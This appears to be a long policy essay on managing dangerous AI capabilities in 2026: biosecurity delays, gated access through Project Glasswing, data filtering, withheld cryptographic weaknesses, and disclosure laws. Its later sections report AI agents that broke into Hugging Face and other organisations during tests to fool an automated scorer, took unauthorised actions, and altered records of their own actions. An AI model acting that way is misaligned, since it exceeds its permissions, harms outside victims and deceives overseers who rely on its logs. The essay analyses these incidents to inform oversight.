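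The exposure model shows why those years matter. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain began vaccinating the public that December, and most people in the world were still waiting for a first dose in mid-2021. The virus kept spreading from person to person while they waited. Testing, manufacture and delivery took almost all of that time, so an AI that could have designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only days. Amodei's "multi-year" estimate is too long for the first doses but about right for protecting most of the world. Software defenders face the same problem on a smaller scale, because installation takes weeks.

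Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example of a virus with no vaccine, and note that when no treatment is possible, publishing research on a pathogen loses its main defensive benefit. So in biology, access to the same model can help an attacker much more than a defender, provided that the model helps the attacker substantially.

The best counter-argument is that language models may not help attackers much. An attacker has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and avoid getting caught, and a written explanation solves none of those problems. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that governments might do better to intervene at a later step. Amodei's argument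 depends on the materials being widely available, so a dangerous model is less dangerous if governments can control who buys those materials.

Those two studies are weak evidence about the risk from current models. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, mainly as sources of information, and the latest models can also plan long projects and correct their own mistakes. But Amodei's post contains no measurements. He describes what sufficiently capable models "may" be able to do, and says that testing should settle the question.

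A suitable test would give two groups the same harmless laboratory task, one with a model and one with only the internet. Suppose 4 out of 50 people succeed with the internet and 6 out of 50 with the model. That is a 50 per cent improvement, but a gap of two people could easily arise by chance, and researchers would need well over a thousand participants to detect a true difference of that size reliably. An average could also hide a large benefit to people with some training, who are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. If the model helped them but not beginners or experts, a study of beginners would wrongly suggest that the model is safe.

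Another objection is that keeping weights closed only delays the spread of a capability. Mishcon de Reya argues that open alternatives improve, thieves steal models and states get what they want regardless. It recommends assuming that attackers have the same tools and building systems that stay secure anyway, as cryptographers do. That is good advice for software, which its makers can redesign, but it is harder to follow in biology, where delay is more valuable because defences take so long to develop.

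Even so, one company can't give defenders much extra time by itself. Suppose a vaccine or another defence takes 24 months to put in place, and open models reach the dangerous capability five months after the closed ones. The delay then covers about a fifth of the time needed. To cover the rest, every developer close to the frontier would have to hold back, including those in China. Amodei accepts this and says testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it would also suffer in a pandemic.

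Governments can also prepare some defences before anyone knows which virus to expect. Stockpiled masks, cleaner indoor air and regular sewage testing work against many pathogens, and most of them need no frontier model. A city that has these defences in place beforehand is exposed for much less time than one that waits for a vaccine. Delaying the publication of dangerous models helps most if governments use the time to make preparations like these.

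Amodei's proposal would also suit his company, since a rich developer can pay for safety tests more easily than a small team that publishes its work for free. He wants to exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. Open models would also need a stricter test that measures what they can do without their refusals, because users can train those away after downloading a model. If the tester underestimates a closed model, the developer can restrict it later, but no one can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

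## Choosing who gets a dangerous capability, and when

A delay helps only if defenders use the time, so it matters who can use a dangerous model in the meantime. A developer has several options between publishing a model and hiding it, and each leaves out different people.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early case for these options. They accepted that publishing software and AI models had mostly done more good than harm. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because nobody can control or recall a published model. They considered three arguments for publication: outsiders can check the model, research moves faster, and more people share control over AI. For each, they looked for a safer way to get the same benefit, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers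 and auditors special access, or involving the public in decisions about AI. They thought governments would have to enforce some of these measures, because developers might not adopt them voluntarily.

Developers have since adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted security teams access to capabilities that the public can't use, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before general release. The alternatives have done least to spread control, because an organisation with gated access has no say over the model and can lose that access overnight, as Anthropic's partners did in June.

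Each developer also sets its own rules. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. CFG acknowledges that those tests don't measure weapons risk, but no common standard required DeepSeek to measure it. CFG wants developers to publish weights only after showing that doing so is safe.

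| Option | Who decides | Who is left out | Can anyone reverse it? | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with guardrails | The developer | Defenders whose work looks like an attack | Yes, within hours | In the developer's logs, or when someone reports a bypass |
| Gated access for vetted defenders | The developer, under government influence | Everyone else, including many foreign organisations | Yes | Misuse by a partner, or attacks on those left out |
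| Delayed publication | The developer | Everyone without early access, until the date | Only before publication | A rival publishes first, or attacks rise afterwards |
| Removing dangerous material from training | The developer | Defenders, who lose the same skills | Downloaders can retrain the model, but nobody can recall it | Late, because retraining happens on private machines |
| Control shared by independent parties | An agreed number of them | Everyone outside the group | Yes for a model, no for knowledge | One party objects, or several turn out to take the same orders |

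A public service is the easiest option to correct. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every user at once. But the developer decides when the safeguards are good enough. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It may have finished the safeguards by then, but it didn't need any outsider to agree that they were ready.

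Delayed publication gives only as much time as competitors allow, and it is most useful when the developer gives defenders access during the delay.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, to find flaws in important software. It began with about 50 partners. Payment Expert (2026) names Apple and JPMorgan Chase among them.

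On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain software that others depend on, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

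Partners that own their code had impressive early results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where it depends on other people, often volunteers, to make the repairs. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November:

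| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, partly because some maintainers asked for everything at once. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step.

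Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results fall well short of what Anthropic promised. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual findings, just 15 more than in September. But over roughly the same two months, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629. Garrity had pointed out in September that the two counts differed, and the reason is still unclear. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral.

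Even by the dashboard's figures, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reported flaws at a rate of about 200 patches every two months. They will probably reject many of these reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports were not security flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Sorting the real dangers from the rest takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

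VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the programme worked, since attackers can't exploit a flaw on a system that already has the fix. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the flaws Anthropic found with similar ones that took longer to fix.

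The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is normal, since researchers by convention wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. But this delay means that outsiders learn whether a gated programme is working only after much of its head start has gone.

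### Complaints from Europe

Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government influenced how many there were. In spring an unnamed official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The official cited security and a shortage of compute. Anthropic replied that compute was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later it announced an expansion twice as large, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. It is unclear why the government's position changed.

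European banks and governments were not in the first group given access. In early May, euro-area finance ministers met to press for it (Yellow, *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days*). That week, EU officials discussed the model's risks in the European Parliament without Anthropic, which had declined to attend because of the short notice (Banking Exchange, *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*). Europeans were still complaining after the June expansion. On 1 October, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said European companies' restricted access to the best American models was a problem (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB/Lagarde*).

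Some of those left out accepted the limits. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to restrict it for now (techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*). A bank also benefits indirectly when the companies that make its software are partners, but nobody else will scan the code the bank wrote itself.

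Excluding customers also sends them to other suppliers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline, and presented the US order as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. If access restrictions push foreign defenders towards open models, the developers of those models have more reason to publish them.

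### Calculating a head start

To estimate whether early access protects a system, compare the lead with the time defenders need:

days to spare = lead − days to find, fix and install.

The lead is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. If finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes 33 days in total, a lead of 120 days, which is close to the average lag of open-weight models, leaves 87 days to spare. Anthropic expected a longer lead for Mythos, predicting in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

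Repairs often take longer than 33 days. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. Anthropic reports a shorter average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The table combines these figures and adds a case in which the flaw first waits 90 days for a reviewer. A negative number shows how many days a system stays exposed after attackers catch up.

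| Case | Days needed | Days to spare, 120-day lead | Days to spare, 240-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair and installation | 33 | 87 | 207 |
| Two weeks to fix, three months to install | 104 | 16 | 136 |
| The same after a 90-day wait for review | 194 | −74 | 46 |
| Equipment updated once a year, worst case | 368 | −248 | −128 |

The last row covers a fix that takes three days and just misses the yearly update. If a hospital's machines have update dates spread evenly over the year, about 32 per cent get the fix within a 120-day lead (117 ÷ 365), and the other 68 per cent are still open to attack when the lead ends. Doubling the lead would still leave 35 per cent exposed, so a longer lead is a poor substitute for replacing such equipment.

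Late admission also shortens an organisation's lead. An organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June started 56 days after the first partners. With a 120-day lead from April, it had 64 days, which is enough for the fast case but not for one that needs 104 days. The slow organisations that most need early access are often the least able to meet a developer's security requirements.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because publishing a fix can put everyone who hasn't installed it at risk well before attackers have an equally good model. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which flaw the patch repairs.

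### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make an open model safer before publishing it by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

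The result shows that filtering the data had some effect and that an open-weight developer was willing to accept a lower score. The model failed 19 per cent of the tasks instead of 9.5. But it still improved on its predecessor by 48 points, about 83 per cent of the possible 57.5. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

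The scores don't show how much harm the filtering prevented. The 9.5-point loss might matter a great deal to a skilled criminal if it came from the hardest tasks, but it might not matter at all if it came from tasks that a user could finish with a few extra attempts. The scores also describe the model as Moonshot built it. Since 4 November, anyone with enough compute has been able to train it further on the kind of material Moonshot left out, much of which is available on the internet. A useful test would measure how much money and time it takes to get the score back to 90.5 per cent. A cost of $500 would stop almost nobody, while $5 million would stop most criminal groups, though not a state.

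The filtering also weakens the model for defenders, such as a security team using Kimi to look for flaws in its own systems. Skilled defenders and capable attackers can both restore the missing knowledge.

Removing a dangerous capability may work better when it depends on specialised facts. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a dangerous virus, so a developer could filter out that knowledge with less harm to the product. The developer would still have to check that users can't easily supply the facts themselves, for example by giving the model a few scientific papers.

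### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers can give the federal government early access to evaluate a model's hacking abilities before a wider release. White House staff went through the details with technology companies on 4 August.

Three unnamed people said the White House's framework for vetting AI models would not apply to open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covered American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

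The administration was soon reconsidering. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. Both versions are voluntary and come from press reports, so an adviser should ask the administration for the current text before relying on either.

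The exemption for open models would have the government test models whose developers can correct a mistake later, and skip the ones that nobody can recall. The argument for it was reasonable. Open models trail closed ones, so by the time an open model reaches a given level, the government has probably tested a closed model that can do the same things. But a closed model's test results are a poor guide to an open model whose users can remove its refusals.

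A rule that includes open models "at the frontier" has to define the frontier. Suppose it covers any model that scores within 5 per cent of the current leader. On 3 December the leader had 368 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so the cut-off would be about 350. An American open model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, would not be tested, although it would have matched the best public model three months earlier. If open models stay a few months behind, they may never qualify, however dangerous they become. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a particular simulated network, would cover them, but officials would have to raise it as defences improve, or it would eventually cover almost every model.

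A voluntary and unpublished framework can also fail without outsiders noticing. If a developer skips the tests, or the government finds a serious problem and the developer releases the model anyway, the public may learn of it only after an attack. Early access gives a government safety information, but it also lets the government try out a new hacking capability before anyone else has a defence.

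### Withholding cryptographic weaknesses

An AI model can also lead to dangerous discoveries even if only its developer ever uses it. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

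The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Officials had already given mixed assessments. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).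 This is useful support from outside the two companies and the US government, though the British agency relied on information from a US briefing.

Withholding the details of an attack is easier to justify for encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can often write a patch in days, but replacing an encryption method means changing browsers, servers, payment systems and equipment all over the world. Defenders also don't need to know how the attack works, because the advice is to move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak.

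Secrecy may not last long enough, though. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they warn that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Everyone else can also learn from their announcement that the search is worth funding. Suppose another developer makes the same discovery in nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI will have finished moving by then if they keep to their schedule, but a bank that needs three years will be exposed for 27 months. Secrecy also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

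Such knowledge gives a few people a power that others can't see. Depending on the weakness, they might be able to read private messages or forge a digital signature. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, and the companies' statement that the public faces no immediate threat may mean that the attacks still take a lot of resources. But victims usually can't tell when someone has broken a code they rely on. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix the weaknesses and to use them first.

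Secrets also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A leaked method for breaking cryptography could be worse because there would be no quick patch.

So although keeping the methods secret seems right for now, I would not leave the two companies and the US government to decide alone for how long. Anthropic already uses a technique that could help. It first publishes each finding in its Glasswing ledger as a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's full text. When the company later publishes the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it had the finding when it published the hash. The two companies could do the same for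 the cryptographic weaknesses and set a date for disclosure. This would give attackers nothing useful, and outsiders could eventually find out how long the companies had known.

### Sharing control among independent parties

Several independent parties could also share control of a dangerous model, so that no company or government could use it alone. Currently, governments test some models and security firms check Glasswing's findings, but neither has a formal vote on who gets access.

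How a model is shared matters more than how many parties share it. Suppose five organisations each keep a full copy, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of losing it to a thief or a corrupt insider. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. Sharing full copies therefore makes the model harder to monopolise but easier to steal.

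The five could instead keep a single encrypted copy and split the key, so that any three can unlock it together but no two can. If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 0.008 per cent. The group would also be more reliable in an emergency. If each party has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a justified use, at least three agree 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single holder. The split key protects only the stored copy, so the parties would also have to watch the machines that run the model after they unlock it.

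These figures hold only if the parties are independent. If three of the five are American companies, one order from the US government could be enough to unlock the model or block it. A better group might include the developer, public bodies from two or three countries and a university, with none of them able to appoint or dismiss another. Such a group would be slow, its members would have to agree in advance on which uses are justified, and everyone outside it would still depend on their judgement.

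A mathematical weakness is harder to share safely because anyone who has read the method knows all of it. Each extra reader could help expose abuse but could also leak the method. For the December discoveries, a few outside cryptographers would be a better check than a large committee, provided they had the right to report how long the companies and officials have held the discoveries.

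## Deciding what firms must disclose

Nobody outside a firm can test, share or restrict a model they don't know exists. Delangue told TIME that regulators can't regulate what they have no transparency into, and that they also have to understand it. A firm can provide transparency by publishing a document, but understanding requires officials who can judge what the document says. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* similarly questions whether political leaders can write good policy while they know so little about AI.

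### How a published fact changes a firm

Disclosure works through a chain of four steps:

1. The firm publishes a fact or reports it to an official.
2. Someone who can judge the fact reads it.
3. That reader has leverage over the firm, for example because they can fine it, sue it or buy from a competitor.
4. The firm changes what it does.

Suppose AI firms know 100 facts that ought to worry outsiders. The table follows those facts along the chain, using invented numbers.

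| Case | Published | Read by someone who can judge | Read by someone with leverage too | Firm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Twice as much published | 80 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Twice as much leverage | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Twice as much published, no extra readers | 80 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

Increasing leverage helps as much as increasing publication, and increasing both gives four times the benefit of increasing neither. In the last row, firms publish twice as much, but nothing improves because the same few experts have to read it all.

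Disclosure can fail at the first step because a firm can't publish what it doesn't know. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It had also missed several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

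Firms can also disclose more than people can read. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A regulator that received the full agent traces Delangue wants would regularly have the same problem.

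### What transparency cannot narrow

Transparency can narrow a gap in information but not a gap in capability. A regulator that was told everything about an unreleased model would know what the model could do but still couldn't do those things itself. A rival 93 days behind the leader would still be 93 days behind after reading the leader's test results. It is now public knowledge that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, for example, but only a few people know how to exploit them.

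Disclosure usually affects capability only when someone uses the information to make a firm share, delay or stop using a model. Disclosing training methods is an exception because it helps rivals directly, which is one reason firms keep them secret. Transparency is therefore a better remedy for secret abuse of a powerful model than for one firm's large lead in capability.

### Which disclosures concern power

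Firms mostly publish information that helps customers choose a product, and much less that would help anyone notice a few people gaining power.

| Subject | Example | Who can use it | Bearing on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data sources, compute used | Customers, copyright holders, researchers | Small, though compute hints at who is ahead |
| Testing | Results on hacking or biology, and the test methods | Customers, governments, other developers | Moderate |
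| Incidents | What a model did, to whom, and when | Victims, rivals, regulators | Moderate |
| Internal deployment | What unreleased models can do and what the firm uses them for | Regulators, legislators | Large |
| Command | Who can direct the strongest models, and who checks them | Directors, regulators, staff | Largest |

Firms usually publish test results when they release a model. But the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a disclosure rule tied to releases would not have covered it. A better rule would apply once a firm starts using a model clearly stronger than its public ones. The firm would report what the model can do, what it is used for and whether it is helping to train its successor.

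The timing of such reports matters because, at METR's doubling time, leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after three months. A regulator who relies on quarterly reports could therefore be judging a firm by a much weaker model than the one the firm is using.

A report on who commands a firm's AI would state how many people can run its strongest model without guardrails, who can change the model's training, and whether anyone reviews the chief executive's use of it. These facts matter because a hidden loyalty is harder to build into a model if people who don't answer to the chief executive have to approve each change to its training.

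The public knows little about the checks on power inside AI firms. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data, but it didn't give the number or explain who could override the controls. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. That overlap makes the foundation a weaker check on the company than its formal control suggests.

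### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on.) Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and compute used to build its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. Companies can respond to the scores and add to their disclosures.

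The latest edition, described by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows a sharp fall:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the fall comes from changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* set stricter criteria for several indicators in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14. But the new companies don't account for the whole fall, because Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2, an average of 15.5. Some companies also withheld information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

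Companies disclose least about their training data and compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They often publish test results, but usually without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

The index also shows that openness does not guarantee transparency. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish their models' weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have published some of the most influential open models, averaged 30, well below the overall average.

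Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure mostly depends on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. A ranking can evidently embarrass a company, but this puts only weak pressure on it, and nobody could make Meta publish more when it lost nearly half its score.

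The index is less useful for judging concentrated power. Every indicator counts for one point, and the scores cover flagship models, which customers can already use. IBM's score of 95 is useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but a firm could score just as well while only its chief executive could use a much stronger unreleased model.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on transparency in frontier AI. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets firms design their own safety practices because they know the technology best, but they must disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check their claims. The law is weaker than its early drafts because legislators gave up several safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s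 AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, and its code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
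| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data; most other documents go to the Commission or to customers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general; a new state office receives reports | The Commission, through its AI Office |
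| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $30 billion in yearly turnover, a $1 million fine is what it earns in about 18 minutes, while a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $900 million.

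SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. This duty comes closest to addressing concentrated power, but it has two gaps. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so an executive's secret use of a model to gain political influence might not count. The duty also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing is exempt.

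SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it counted as that kind of deception. California keeps individual reports confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

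Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The paper calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. All three state laws could lose force, though, if Congress passes the Great American AI Act. This bipartisan draft bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it in Congress by early December.

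The European Commission can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

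In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and both companies' models got out during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Act, the law with the largest fines, does not apply to a developer's strongest models until the developer sells them.

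### The 2026 break-ins as a test of disclosure

In the summer of 2026, four leading developers confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Their disclosures show how the chain works in practice. The table gives the dates for OpenAI and Anthropic, and for an incident in a British government test.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned whose model it was |
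|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Ended 13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | 21 July |
| Three incidents with Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth with Anthropic's models | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a British test | July | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |

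OpenAI's disclosure had its quickest effect on a rival. Two days after the announcement, without any action by a regulator, Anthropic began to review its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic already had experts who could judge OpenAI's account, and it had full control over its own tests.

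The disclosures helped some victims more than others. Hugging Face had already stopped its intruder, so it mainly learned from OpenAI's report who was responsible. OpenAI also reported the flaw its models had used to the software's maker, which could then fix it, and said it would notify the owners of other accounts its models had entered. Anthropic's review helped the affected organisations more, because the first two it contacted had not noticed the break-ins. One of the incidents had exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data.

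The disclosures gave regulators a starting point, and without them the Commission might not have known what to ask. Its requests, which became public about 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Chan and Ortutay note that Meta's came days before Zuckerberg's essay on concentration. Rivals can learn from a bare confirmation that the problem is common, but they need to know how the model got out to check their own systems. Victims need dates and the names of affected accounts.

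Legal deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day a firm discovers it, so they would have done little to shorten the longest delays. Anthropic published its first three cases within six days of finding them, but it took about seven months to find the fourth. Legislators who want earlier warnings should therefore require firms to monitor their tests as well as report on them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

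Outsiders mainly found problems that the firms had not looked for. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, which suggests that the prospect of an outside inquiry made it search more carefully. Anthropic had also meant to exclude internet access from its own tests. When the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access, the model took unauthorised actions.

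OpenAI had said in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already generate the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed, agents had altered the records of their own actions. A regulator who received only the firm's logs could therefore be misled by the model's alterations as well as by the firm.

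Early reports can also be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims, and that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. A law could allow for this by requiring a short notice within days and a full report later, without punishing honest corrections.

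### Attackers, selective reports and cost

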